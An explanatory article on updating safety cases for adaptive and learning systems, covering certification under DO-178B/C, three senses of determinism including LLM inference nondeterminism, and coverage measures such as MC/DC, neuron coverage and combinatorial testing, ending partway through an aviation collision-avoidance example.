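# Updating Safety Cases to Show Determinism and Coverage in Systems That Change

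## What is a safety case, and why does it fail when the system changes?

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. The organisation that builds or operates the system usually writes it, and a regulator or an independent assessor examines it. This definition follows UK Defence Standard 00-56, whose wording *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes as highly cited.

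The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, eight years after the fire at Windscale. Offshore oil and gas followed after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, and the railways after the King's Cross fire and the Clapham derailment. Regulators reasoned that they could set the goals, but that the people who design and run a plant know best how to reach them. Detailed rules would also lag behind any industry that changes quickly. Habli and colleagues concede that safety cases can become mere paperwork, as the review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan showed. They also concede that robust evidence of the method's effectiveness is lacking, and industries have adopted it mostly because it looks sensible.

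An adaptive system is one whose behaviour changes after approval, because it learns or reconfigures itself, or because its developers retrain and re-release it. Examples include flight controllers that retune themselves after damage and robots that adjust to unfamiliar streets. Such systems are hard to cover with a safety case, because the case describes the system as it was when the case was written.

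### The parts, in one small example

Diemert and Weber (2022), in *Safety-Critical Adaptation in Self-Adaptive Systems*, use the example of a robot that delivers parcels along city sidewalks. If it misjudges where the sidewalk ends, it may drive into traffic. An invented, much simplified safety case for such a robot could look like this:

| Part | Role | In the robot's case |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The statement that the reader should accept | The robot does not drive off the sidewalk during deliveries |
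| Context | The limits within which the claim holds | Listed downtown streets, fair weather, software version 1.0 |
| Argument | The reasoning that leads from smaller claims to the main one | The robot can leave the sidewalk only if it misplaces the edge or fails to stop after losing sight of it, and both are rare enough to accept |
| Evidence | The results that support the smaller claims | Edge-detection trials on the listed streets; braking tests |
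| Assumption | A condition that the argument needs and does not prove | Sidewalk edges keep the appearance they had during the trials |

Engineers often draw a safety case in Goal Structuring Notation, a diagram language in which rectangles hold claims, parallelograms hold the reasoning between them, and circles refer to evidence. The notation shows the reasoning so that others can challenge it, but the Safety-Critical Systems Club, which maintains the notation, cautions in its *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021) that using it does not establish that an argument is true.

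In that standard, an assumption attached to a claim applies to the whole argument beneath it and is not repeated further down. This rule matters a good deal for systems that change, because if the assumption turns out to be false, every branch below loses support, including branches that don't mention it.

The computer scientist John Rushby of SRI International wrote the same structure as a line of logic. Parts of a safety case, according to Rushby (2009), in *A Safety-Case Approach For Certifying Adaptive Systems*, can take the form of a theorem:

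A₁, …, Aₙ, S ⊢ C

Here S is the system or its design, C is the claim, and A₁ to Aₙ are the assumptions. The symbol ⊢ means that C follows from what is on its left. Automated proof tools can check such a theorem, and a proof will not succeed until the engineers have stated every assumption it needs. People then judge whether those assumptions are plausible. A change can affect S, any of the assumptions, or C.

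### Three kinds of change

The mildest kind of change is switching among preset configurations, each a fixed state of the system's code, parameters and settings. Aircraft do this through gain scheduling, which the NASA engineer Stephen Jacklin describes in *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software* (2008). A gain is a number that sets how strongly a controller reacts. Designers work out a set of gains for each of many flight conditions, and the flight computer picks the stored set that suits the current airspeed, altitude and so on. At any one condition the controller is fixed, so engineers can test it with long-trusted methods. This works as long as a manageable number of conditions describes the flying, but not for a damaged aircraft, because nobody can list in advance all the ways a wing or control surface might fail.

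Learning during operation is meant for exactly that situation. The controller adjusts itself in flight, in some designs through a neural network whose weights (the numbers that determine its output) shift with every error. At step k the learning rule updates a weight w as follows:

w(k+1) = w(k) + Δw, where Δw = f(e)

The correction Δw depends on the error e, which may be the difference between the aircraft's desired and actual responses. Each nonzero correction produces a new configuration that no engineer has examined.

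In the remaining kind, the developers retrain the system offline, freeze the result and release it. *Verification of Adaptive Systems*, a 2016 report by Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), discusses a fuel gauge whose developers trained a neural network to turn sensor readings into a fuel level and then fixed the weights. Because the weights were fixed, the developers could test the network against separate data and show mathematically that it stayed well behaved between the tested points. If they retrained it on fresh data, they would have to repeat this work for the new network.

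Authors disagree on whether all of this counts as "adaptive". Jacklin calls gain scheduling partial adaptation, whereas Wilkinson and colleagues exclude it because the system only looks up answers that someone prepared in advance. The broader definition is more useful for a safety case, because even a look-up can put the system into a configuration for which the case has no evidence.

Diemert and Weber divide systems that adapt themselves into a managed system, which does the job, and a managing system, which monitors the managed system and its surroundings and changes its configuration. In the delivery robot, the managed system finds the sidewalk and drives along it, while the managing system might detect rain and load the settings for wet paving. The managing system typically runs a loop in which it monitors the conditions, analyses whether the goals are still being met, plans a change,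 executes it, and keeps what it has learned in a shared store of knowledge. With retraining, a development team and its tools do this work from outside the system.

Diemert and Weber look for hazards in the managed system because it is the only part that interacts with the street. They define an adaptation as safe if neither the new configuration nor the change to it brings the managed system into a hazardous state. A robot with excellent settings for both dry and wet paving could still briefly lose track of the sidewalk's edge while switching between them.

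### Why certifiers want a final configuration

The conflict with conventional approval is clearest in civil aviation, because its software standard, DO-178B, is explicit about what developers must deliver. RTCA, a private association of aeronautical organisations, issued the standard in 1992 and has since revised it as DO-178C. The FAA accepts other means of compliance, but Jacklin observes that developers generally treat DO-178B as a set of requirements because nobody has defined the alternatives.

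Under DO-178B, developers write down what the software must do, derive tests from those requirements, set the criteria for passing, and then show that the code passes. Each step assumes that the behaviour is already settled. Rushby describes conventional certification as approving a "final, complete, configuration" that will not change in operation. A fully adaptive controller will learn some of its behaviour in flight, so its requirements are deliberately incomplete, and Rushby saw no clear way it could comply.

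The difficulty is also practical, because the learned parameters are generally real numbers, so even a narrow permitted range contains infinitely many possible configurations. Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that no amount of review, testing or conventional analysis can show that the system meets its requirements in all of them. Testing is also hard because the system's exact internal state is unknown after a period of learning, and without it testers often have no way to work out what the correct output of a test would be.

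How much of the standard is actually in trouble? Less than one might expect, on Jacklin's count. He sorted the demands of DO-178B into 25 topics and judged six of them harder for adaptive software than for conventional software:

- the performance requirements;
- the software requirements, including those derived from them;
- the verification plan;
- the test cases and procedures;
- the overall plan for certification;
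- the records of the software's life cycle.

Source code, configuration records, quality assurance and most of the rest are no worse than usual. But the six include nearly everything an assessor would use to find out what the software should do and how to check that it does.

The learning algorithm is the one real difference between an adaptive controller and an ordinary one. Engineers would have to show that it settles on a correct solution soon enough to help. Jacklin explains why this is hard even for a network that just adds up six weighted inputs to give one output. Determining the six weights requires the correct output for at least six independent sets of inputs. The inputs may not be independent, since two motion sensors on the same wing largely repeat each other. In that case, several sets of weights fit equally well, or the algorithm may not settle at all. Learning can also go wrong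 once the aircraft is flying smoothly, because the control errors become tiny and the algorithm starts to learn from sensor noise, which can turn good weights into bad ones.

Simulation helps, but the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of parameters. Testing every combination of five values for each of ten parameters takes almost ten million runs. Meanwhile, certifiers often want failure rates below one in a billion for a single system without backup.

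Some developers of airborne software rejected this diagnosis, arguing that existing methods could satisfy every guideline in DO-178B. Jacklin replied that developers can certainly produce the documents, but the standard provides no measure of whether they are adequate. The FAA and the engineers it designates must decide that, and they had no precedent to go by because, in 2008, the FAA had approved no adaptive flight control for commercial airspace except gain scheduling. Jacklin's argument seems stronger to me because it explains why compliance on paper had not led to approvals.

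Seven years later, the obstacle was much the same. In *Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems*, a study for NASA, Bhattacharyya, Cofer and colleagues (2015) traced it to the idea that developers must completely specify and verify correct behaviour before operation. They saw "serious barriers" to adaptive control and to artificial intelligence, which designers wanted to use for decisions that human pilots normally make.

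Rushby proposed safety cases as a way around this. A standard such as DO-178B specifies the evidence but leaves the argument for safety unstated, which is tolerable in a conservative field with decades of experience. In a safety case, the developers must state the argument, and they can fit it to the system at hand. For a neural network, they have to identify the hazards it could introduce and show that the design controls them, but they need not prove that it has learned the "correct" weights. Jacklin, however, understood a safety case as an argument that the developers had followed every best practice. He doubted that such an argument shows that the system is safe, though he granted that the same doubt applies to DO-178B.

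### How a change breaks the case

Even if one accepts Rushby's proposal, the case's central theorem is about a particular system S. Engineers have historically treated safety cases as static documents to be completed before deployment, as Diemert and Weber note, so the case does not change when the system does.

The evidence in the delivery robot's safety case comes from trials of version 1.0. If the robot has since learned new settings, the results are still true of version 1.0, but they don't directly support claims about the safety of the robot now on the street. How serious this problem is depends on the kind of change. Developers can test every preset in advance, and they can repeat the trials on a retrained version before they release it, but they have no chance to test each change in a robot that learns while it drives before the change takes effect.

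Some of the old evidence may well remain valid, such as braking tests if nothing has affected the brakes. In aviation, the guideline ARP-4754A, which Wilkinson and colleagues summarise, has anyone who proposes to modify an aircraft system begin by analysing how the modification affects the original safety assessments. But this procedure starts with a proposal, and a controller that learns in flight changes without one.

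Assumptions can stop holding even when the system stays the same. Diemert and Weber imagine a city that paints some sidewalk edges bright red to mark no-stopping zones, after which the robot may fail to recognise those edges. Rushby describes a real case from 12 May 1997, when the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, were trying to recover from a major upset. The aircraft was rolling at more than 40 degrees per second. Its fault-detection mechanisms treated that rate as implausible, although it was real, and reset a data bus, so the pilots lost their instruments during the recovery.

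Adaptive controllers are especially exposed to this because engineers design them for emergencies, such as damage to the aircraft, when ordinary assumptions no longer hold. The usual proof that such a controller is stable relies on a Lyapunov function, a quantity that behaves rather like stored energy. It is positive whenever the aircraft is away from its intended state, and it never increases over time. The proof requires a mathematical description of the aircraft, and Jacklin points out that once damage changes the aircraft, the proof no longer establishes stability.

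Finally, the claim itself can remain true but stop being relevant. The robot's case covers listed downtown streets in fair weather. Its owners wanted it to adapt so that they could send it to more places, and once it has settings for rain and older paving, they will presumably use them. The claim about dry downtown streets may still be sound, but it has little bearing on how safe the robot is on a wet evening in the suburbs.

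Freezing the system would not solve the problem either, because the city will keep repainting its sidewalks. Some engineers therefore propose renewing the safety case with each change, either by revising the old one or by generating a new one from templates, models and fresh evidence. A renewed case would at least refer to the current version. It is harder to decide whether anyone should rely on it, because the system will probably change again, and the people who encounter it need to know what they can count on in the meantime. Can a renewed safety case establish which behaviours stay fixed from one configuration to the next, and which situations its claims cover?

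## In what sense can a changing system be deterministic?

Engineers usually call a system deterministic if the same input always gives the same output. That works well for a system that stays the same. For a system that changes, people use the word for three different properties:

- Repeatability means that in one configuration, the same input and internal state always give the same output.
- Invariance means that a stated property holds in every configuration that the system is able to adopt.
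- Predictability means that someone can work out the output in advance with the means available.

Evidence for one of these often leaves the others open, as a small example shows.

### An oven controller that learns

Suppose a controller heats an industrial oven. The error is how many degrees the oven is below its target temperature. The controller multiplies the error by a gain k and uses the result as the heater's power in percent, treating anything below 0 as 0 and anything above 100 as 100. It learns k from experience and can set it anywhere from 0.5 to 2.

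| Error | Power if k = 0.5 | Power if k = 1 | Power if k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 (oven too hot) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0 (on target) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 30 | 15% | 30% | 60% |
| 200 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

While k stays at 0.5, an error of 30 always gives 15%, so the controller is repeatable. But the output for that error is not invariant, because it rises to 60% once k reaches 2.

However, the heater is off for every permitted k whenever the error is zero or less. Every permitted k is positive, so multiplying it by such an error never gives a positive result, and the controller treats a negative result as 0. An engineer can therefore be sure of this behaviour without knowing what the controller has learned, provided that k stays in its range. If a fault set k to −1, an oven that was 10 degrees too hot would get 10% power.

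The general form of this is short. EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, defines a machine-learning model in its concept paper on the subject as a parameterised function from inputs to outputs. For a system that learns during operation, at time t:

yₜ = f(xₜ, θₜ) and θₜ₊₁ = g(θₜ, xₜ)

Here x is the input, y is the output, θ represents the learned parameters and g is the learning rule. If neither f nor g involves chance, the system is deterministic in the sense that its starting parameters and the inputs so far completely determine its output. It can still give a different output for the same x later.

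Suppose the oven's gain k starts at 0.5 and the learning rule adds 0.3 after each day the oven heats up too slowly. After five slow days, k is 2, and an error of 30 gives 60% power instead of 15%. None of this is random, so anyone with the starting gain and a full log of the inputs could replay the week and get the same outputs. But an operator who sees only the error and the power would probably think the controller was erratic.

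*Testing in a Non-Deterministic World* (Firesmith and Binder, 2016) distinguishes apparent from actual non-determinism and lists hidden variables among the causes. The oven's gain is a hidden variable for anyone who can't read it from the controller's memory.

Invariance is a statement about all the permitted parameters at once. If Θ is the set of values that θ can take, D is the set of inputs in question and P is the property, then:

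P(x, f(x, θ)) holds for every θ in Θ and every x in D

For the oven, Θ is the range of k, from 0.5 to 2, and P is the rule that the power is 0 if the error is zero or less. The formula does not require the system to be repeatable. If k varied randomly within its range, the power at an error of 30 could differ from one run to the next, but the heater would still be off whenever the oven was at or above its target temperature.

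In a similar example from flight control, Rushby reports in *Certification for Adaptive Controls* that his colleague Ashish Tiwari used automated proof to verify properties of an adaptive controller, although its implementation was not deterministic.

### What the official definitions count as an input

Is the learning oven deterministic? The official definitions give different answers, mostly because they treat the learned gain differently.

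BSI (2024), the British standards body, calls a system non-deterministic if it can give different outputs for identical inputs while working as designed. This wording comes from a preview of the second version of BSI Flex 1903, a vocabulary for new kinds of aircraft, and may have changed since. BSI notes that one possible cause is a learning mechanism that draws on the system's earlier experience. By this definition, the learning oven is non-deterministic even if a replay of its log would match perfectly, because only the error counts as an input.

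Aviation regulators use a different definition in their guidance on multi-core processors, which run several programs at the same time. EASA's *AMC 20-193 Use of multi-core processors* (2022) and the FAA's *Use of Multi-Core Processors* (2024) both take it from DO-297, a standard for computers that several aircraft systems share. Under the DO-297 definition, a deterministic system gives a result that someone can predict, usually from what the system has already done and the data it has handled. The result must also arrive within a set time, and do so repeatably.

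The time limit is there because programs on different cores compete for the same memory and connections and delay each other. A correct command calculated too late may be as dangerous as a wrong one.

One could argue that the learning oven meets the DO-297 definition, since the definition includes preceding operations and data, but relying on this would be a stretch. Both agencies wrote the guidance for an "intended final configuration", with the settings chosen and all the software installed, and they assume that each program stays on the core it was assigned at start-up.

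They leave some room for change. A developer who wants to move programs between cores during operation can justify it by limiting the system to prequalified configurations. Engineers can then examine every configuration beforehand, as with gain scheduling.

EASA has published two definitions of determinism that don't quite match. Its definition for multi-core processors includes predictability. In its concept paper on machine learning, EASA calls a system deterministic if identical inputs produce identical outputs, and defines predictability separately as the degree to which someone can correctly forecast the system's state. Too little information or too much complexity can limit the predictability of even a deterministic system.

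DO-178C seems to define determinism more strictly. According to Rapita Systems, which sells verification tools, multi-core systems cannot satisfy the DO-178C definition, so the regulators chose the one from DO-297. Rapita's *Do the certification authorities agree on the definitions* warns that authorities may interpret the newer definitions differently and advises developers to settle the meaning with their own authority early. Rapita has a commercial interest here, but the advice is reasonable given how far the published definitions differ.

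An older approach included the system's state in the definition. Neidhoefer (2007), in *Determinism and autonomy in the National Airspace System*, separated "ideal" from "functional" determinism, and the ideal version takes the current state and control inputs as given. If k counts as part of the state, the learning oven is deterministic in this sense. A safety case can avoid much of the ambiguity by listing what has to stay the same. For example, an assessor can check the claim that "with k = 0.5 and software version 1.0, an error of 30 gives 15% power".

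### Deterministic but unpredictable

In *Deterministic v Stochastic Behaviour of Software*, Ladkin, Thimbleby and Thomas (2024) call a program "nominally deterministic" if its starting memory and the inputs so far fix its state at every stage. This is the same idea as determinism in the whole history. They show that such a program can still be unpredictable, and they reject the argument some engineers make that because software is deterministic, statistics cannot describe its failures.

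One of their examples is the pseudo-random number generator, a program that turns a starting value into numbers that look random. The same starting value always produces the same numbers, so software that uses them can be tested. But with a good generator, the only practical way to find the next number is to run the generator.

Their other example is chaotic iteration, in which a program feeds the result of a simple formula back into it over and over. The biologist Robert May studied a well-known formula of this kind, one version of which is:

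x ← 4x(1 − x)

After ten rounds, a starting value of 0.300 gives about 0.043 and a starting value of 0.301 gives about 0.620. The calculation is repeatable, since every run from 0.300 on the same machine ends at the same value, but an error of 0.001 in measuring the starting value makes a forecast useless after ten rounds. Computers also round most numbers, and Ladkin and colleagues point out that after enough rounds the computed value can be far from the mathematically correct one, however precise the arithmetic.

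Statistics comes in through the inputs. A program handles some inputs correctly and fails on others, and which ones is a settled fact about the program. If inputs arrive with certain frequencies, then the program has a probability of failure:

p(θ) = the sum of Q(x) over all inputs x on which the program fails

Q(x) is the probability that x is the next input. I have written p(θ) because learning can change which inputs cause a failure.

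Suppose the delivery robot's network misreads one in 10,000 of the sidewalk images it encounters on its routes. It would misread those same images every time, but the chance that it misreads the next image is one in 10,000. So Ladkin and colleagues are right that determinism doesn't rule out statistical evidence. However, this error rate applies only to one configuration and one mix of streets, and retraining or a new neighbourhood can change it.

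Real systems often aren't repeatable to begin with. Ladkin and colleagues give a partial list of conditions that a system must meet before the same inputs reliably give the same results:

- The hardware has no intermittent faults.
- The system keeps no memory from one use to the next, which rules out databases.
- The software has no race conditions, errors in which the result depends on which of two operations happens to finish first. Such errors killed patients treated with the Therac-25 radiation machine.
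- All connected systems meet the same standard, which rules out even clocks.
- External signals do not interrupt a session at arbitrary moments.

A learning system violates the condition on memory by design, so testers who want repeatable results have to save the learned parameters and restore them before each run. The choice of compiler, the tool that translates source code into machine instructions, can also matter. The C language standard leaves the effect of some statements up to the compiler, so the same source code can behave differently with a different compiler.

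### Why a frozen neural network can fail to repeat itself

In practice, even a neural network with fixed weights can produce different outputs from the same input, although it has stopped learning and is, on paper, an ordinary mathematical function.

The underlying cause is rounding. A neural network adds up long lists of numbers, and a computer keeps only a limited number of digits after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. For example, a computer that adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰ gets 0, because rounding removes the 0.1, but it gets 0.1 if it subtracts 10²⁰ from itself before adding the 0.1. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* illustrated this with eight numbers whose exact sum is zero. Adding them in 10,000 random orders produced 102 different totals.

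Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, found that repeating the same matrix multiplication on a graphics processor gives results that are identical down to the last bit. The usual explanation for changes in the order of addition was parallel hardware. A graphics processor divides a sum among many cores, and if each core adds its share to a common total as soon as it finishes, the order of addition depends on which cores finish first. Some programs do add numbers this way, but the lab found that language models normally don't when they produce answers.

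They traced the problem mainly to batching, in which a server running a language model processes requests from several users together. When there are few requests, the software may split each sum among several cores so that none are idle, and when there are many, it may give each sum to a single core. The split affects the rounding, so a user's answer can depend on how busy the server is, although no information passes between users. The server as a whole is repeatable, since an identical set of requests would give identical answers, but it isn't repeatable for any one user, because the other requests aren't part of that user's input.

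To measure the effect, the researchers asked Qwen3-235B, a large openly available language model, 1,000 times to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman. They set the model to always pick the most probable next token (a word or part of a word), so chance should have played no role. They got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens and diverged at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens and eight as New York City.

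The researchers then replaced the arithmetic routines with versions that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers were now identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 42 seconds with the best version of these routines and 26 with the standard software, though the researchers had made little effort to optimise the new routines. Later that month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) described how the developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, had built on this work.

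The experiment used one model and one prompt, so 80 out of 1,000 is not a general rate. It does show that fixed weights aren't enough for repeatability, and that engineers can restore repeatability by giving up some speed. A delivery robot that processes one image at a time on its own computer presumably avoids the batching problem. But Thinking Machines Lab notes that the same calculation may give a different result on another processor model or software version, so the robot's safety case should treat the processor and software libraries as part of the configuration.

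### Which sense matters for safety

Repeatability matters for testing because many developers assume that the same test will always yield the same result. Firesmith and Binder warn that where this is false, bugs become rare, intermittent and hard to diagnose. With a repeatable system, an assessor can rerun a trial and an investigator can replay an accident. But a rerun on the old configuration doesn't show how the system behaves after a change.

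Invariance is what carries a safety claim from one configuration to the next. In Rushby's notation, where assumptions A and a system S support a claim C, an invariance proof has this form:

A, S(θ) ⊢ C for every θ in Θ

For the oven, A includes the assumption that k stays between 0.5 and 2, and C is that the heater is off when the error is zero or less. The proof doesn't use the actual value of k, so it remains valid after the controller learns a new one. Engineers would still need evidence that k cannot leave its range. A separate safety monitor might enforce the limits, for example.

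Tests can also check properties of this kind. Firesmith and Binder recommend judging a non-deterministic system by whether it meets general goals, with a set of acceptable results instead of a single correct one. When the oven's error is 30, any power from 15% to 60% would be acceptable.

That requirement is rather loose because an invariant must hold in every configuration, and the more freedom a system has to adapt, the less one can say about all of its configurations. If the designers restricted k to between 0.9 and 1.1, the power at an error of 30 would always be between 27% and 33%, but the controller could hardly adapt to a heater that had lost half its strength.

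Predictability is probably the least essential of the three for the safety case. An engineer can prove that the heater stays off in a hot oven without being able to predict its power at noon tomorrow. Predictability matters more to the people who work alongside the system and have to anticipate what it will do.

None of these properties makes a system safe. If the oven's thermometer sticks at 30 degrees below the target, a controller with k = 2 repeatably and predictably applies 60% power for as long as the fault lasts, even after the oven has become dangerously hot. The invariance proof is still correct, because it is about the error the controller receives, which never reaches zero.

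## What does it mean for a safety case to cover a situation?

A robot's safety case can cover rain in two senses. The developers may have listed rain among the conditions in which the robot is safe, or they may have evidence that it is safe in rain. Declared coverage is the set of situations in which the developers say the safety case's claims hold. Evidenced coverage is the part of declared coverage that tests, proofs or field data support.

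Suppose the delivery robot's safety case lists 40 downtown streets, and its developers ran trials on 30 of them. The other ten are part of the declared coverage, but the trials provide evidence about them only if someone can argue that they closely resemble the 30. The developers need a similar argument even for the 30 streets, because the trials took place on particular days with particular crowds and parked cars. A proof can cover more situations than trials can. For example, the proof about the oven's heater covers every error of zero or less and every permitted gain.

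Developers can extend declared coverage in a minute, for example by adding "and light rain", but the trials to support the addition may take weeks. A figure such as "95% coverage" is also meaningless unless readers know what the developers counted.

### What developers can count

| What they count | What full coverage means | How the robot could still fail |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Tests have run every part of the program | The program runs correctly, but the network has learned the wrong thing |
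| Requirements | Each requirement has a test or other evidence | Nobody wrote a requirement about red sidewalk edges |
| Hazards | Each known hazard has a safeguard, with evidence that it works | Nobody thought of wet leaves |
| Conditions in the operational domain | Each listed condition, or each small group of them, has evidence | The failure needs a larger group, or a condition that isn't on the list |

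For a machine-learning component, these counts overlap. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, a NASA report (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024), describes such a component's operational domain as its input space, meaning the inputs it is required to handle. The evidence it recommends includes a check of how well this input space and the data cover the requirements. But the report doesn't specify how much coverage is enough, and it deals mainly with networks that stop learning before use.

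### Why code coverage stops at the weights

For civil aviation software whose failure could be catastrophic, DO-178C requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), a demanding measure of test coverage for ordinary code. A condition is a single true-or-false question, and a decision combines one or more conditions to choose what happens next. Among other things, the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome of its decision on its own.

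Suppose the robot's program contains the rule "stop if the edge is lost or there is an obstacle ahead". Three tests are enough:

| Test | Edge lost? | Obstacle ahead? | Robot stops? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No |
| 2 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 3 | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in whether the robot has lost the edge, and their outcomes differ, which shows that losing the edge affects the outcome on its own. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for the obstacle. If a programmer had typed "and" instead of "or", the robot would have kept going in tests 2 and 3. MC/DC does not require the fourth combination, a lost edge and an obstacle together. The number of tests it saves grows quickly with the number of conditions. A decision with ten independent conditions needs as few as 11 tests, while trying every combination takes 1,024.

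MC/DC works because programmers write the behaviour into the decisions, but a neural network's program has hardly any decisions. It multiplies inputs by weights, adds up the results and, in many designs, replaces negative sums with zero. That replacement may be the only decision in the central calculation. A single image will usually produce both positive and negative sums, so it can achieve full MC/DC of that part of the code.

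The network would run the same code even if its weights were random. If the developers retrain it and it stops recognising brick paving, they can repeat the old tests and get 100% code coverage again. Code coverage is still useful for finding mistakes in the software around the network, such as a routine that loads images upside down, but it gives almost no information about what the network has learned.

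### The rise and decline of neuron coverage

Researchers therefore looked for something inside the network to count. DeepXplore, a 2017 paper and testing system, introduced the first coverage measure for neural networks, according to Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*. It treats a neuron, one of the network's small calculating units, rather like a line of code. A neuron counts as covered once its output exceeds a chosen threshold in at least one test:

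neuron coverage = covered neurons ÷ all neurons

If a set of test images pushes 800 of 1,000 neurons past the threshold, neuron coverage is 80%. Some later, finer measures divide each neuron's output range into sections and count the sections that the tests reach. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes another, which counts combinations of neurons within a layer.

However, the comparison with code is weak. A faulty line of code usually has to run before it can cause a failure, so tests that never run it can't find the fault. But in a neural network, the same neurons may be active when the network correctly recognises a sidewalk and when it mistakes a bicycle lane for one.

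Experiments soon raised doubts about coverage too. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) examined adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a network fail. These examples were spread throughout the finely divided space that the coverage measures define, while natural inputs were sparse. High-coverage testing had probably found faults because the search already targeted adversarial inputs, and coverage itself may have contributed little.

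The best-known criticism came a year later, when Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) found in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* that raising neuron coverage made test sets worse. The tests found fewer defects, used less natural inputs and led the network to favour some answers over others. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) recounts another experiment, in which researchers generated tests with a coverage-driven tool and retrained models on them. This raised coverage but did not improve the models' quality.

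In 2023, a new measure called Neural Coverage, or NLC, appeared to solve several of these problems. It has no threshold. Instead, it measures how widely the neurons' outputs vary, and how they vary together, across the test set. Kim and colleagues object that this isn't coverage at all, because adding tests can lower the score. Their example is a neuron that outputs 10 and −10 in two tests, which gives a variance of 100. Two more tests with outputs of 5 and −5 reduce it to 62.5, although the larger set includes everything in the smaller one. A coverage measure f should satisfy a simple rule:

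if test set X is part of test set Y, then f(X) ≤ f(Y)

As a remedy, NLC's inventors had proposed ignoring any test that would lower the score, but the score then depends on the order of the tests. In the example, running the tests with smaller outputs first gives a final score of 62.5, while running those with larger outputs first gives 100. When Kim and colleagues shuffled standard image sets 20 times, the lowest score for one network was 10.42% below the highest. NLC also has no maximum, so developers can't use it to decide when they have tested enough.

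A more basic objection to every measure of this kind is that coverage is not the same as the power to find faults. A test set made up only of strange cases might expose many faults but leave ordinary cases untested. Kim and colleagues also defend tests that the network only narrowly passes, because retraining could turn them into failures. They altered images slightly without changing a network's answers, then tried both versions on 101 networks with planted faults. The altered images exposed 46 of the faults and the originals 44, a tiny difference but enough to counter a claim that such images must make a weaker test set.

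Most of this work concerned images. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested several coverage measures on five language models. The measures worked fairly well for detecting variety in a test set, tracking one kind of variety in 26 of 33 set-ups and another in 30. They worked poorly for detecting errors, since inputs that caused errors added only 0.32% more coverage than inputs with harmless noise. Most of the gain in coverage therefore came from the inputs being new. Using coverage to guide the search for adversarial inputs produced slightly more of them (4.56% according to the abstract, 3.35% according to the introduction).

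Low neuron coverage can be a sign that developers' tests are too similar, but a high score is not a reason to call a situation covered. The score is especially hard to interpret for a system that changes, because a neuron may respond to different features after retraining. Coverage could be 80% both before and after retraining even if the two sets of tests check different things.

### Counting combinations of conditions

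Developers can also count the conditions around the network without examining its internals. Suppose they describe the robot's operational domain with ten conditions, such as light, surface, slope and crowding, each with four possible values. This gives 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations. Testing them all at ten minutes per trial would take about 20 years of continuous work.

Combinatorial testing settles for smaller groups. There are 45 ways to choose two conditions out of ten, and each choice allows 4 × 4 combinations of values:

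- pairs: 45 × 16 = 720
- triples: 120 × 64 = 7,680

Each trial sets all ten conditions, so it covers 45 pairs. Covering all 720 pairs takes at least 16 trials, and in practice a few dozen well-chosen ones are enough. The developers could run 50 trials in a little over eight hours.

The 50 trials would also have left 1,048,526 combinations untried. If the robot always fails on wet paving at night, one of the trials will reveal it. If it fails only on wet paving at night beside a brick edge, the trials may miss it, because they can cover at most 6,000 of the 7,680 three-way combinations. Testing every pair is reasonable when failures depend on few conditions. That seems plausible for a rule a programmer wrote, but less so for a network that combines thousands of pixels at once. One successful trial per pair also doesn't establish a failure rate, which takes far more trials.

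The same counting can compare two operational domains, or the datasets that represent them. Lanus, Freeman, Kuhn and Kacker, from Virginia Tech and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), proposed such a measure in *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning* (2021). If A is the set of combinations of a chosen size in the old data, and B is the set in the new data, then:

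difference = combinations in B but not in A ÷ all combinations in B

Here is a small invented case with three conditions:

| Data | Surface | Light | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Dry | Day | Grey |
| Old | Dry | Night | Grey |
| Old | Wet | Day | Grey |
| New | Dry | Day | Grey |
| New | Wet | Night | Grey |

Every value in the new data also appears in the old data, so a checklist of individual conditions shows no gap. But the old data lack one of the six distinct pairs in the new data, wet and night, so the difference is one in six, or about 17%. The direction of the comparison matters because counting the old pairs missing from the new data gives two in seven, and those two pairs only describe situations that the robot no longer encounters.

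This suits a system whose operational domain shifts, because the result lists the combinations that need new evidence. Lanus and colleagues presented it as a way to predict how a model trained on one dataset will perform on another. However, the measure does not account for how often each combination occurs. If night deliveries rise from 1% to 60% of the robot's work, the difference may be zero even though the robot's overall failure rate has changed a great deal.

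### Writing down the operational domain

All of these counts depend on a list of conditions that somebody has to write. EASA wants developers to describe the operational domain of the whole system and, in finer detail, that of its machine-learning component, but it does not prescribe a method. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) proposes one and tries it on a system that warns pilots of mid-air collisions.

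The system imitates ACAS X, which looks up its advice in precalculated tables. The tables are so large that certified aircraft computers have trouble storing them, so the developers compress them with neural networks. One network gives vertical advice, such as "climb", and another gives horizontal advice. In the 2025 preprint of the paper, Werner and colleagues first set limits for the whole system. It may operate between 10,000 and 66,000 feet, in one class of European airspace, when both aircraft broadcast their positions and the weather is not adverse.

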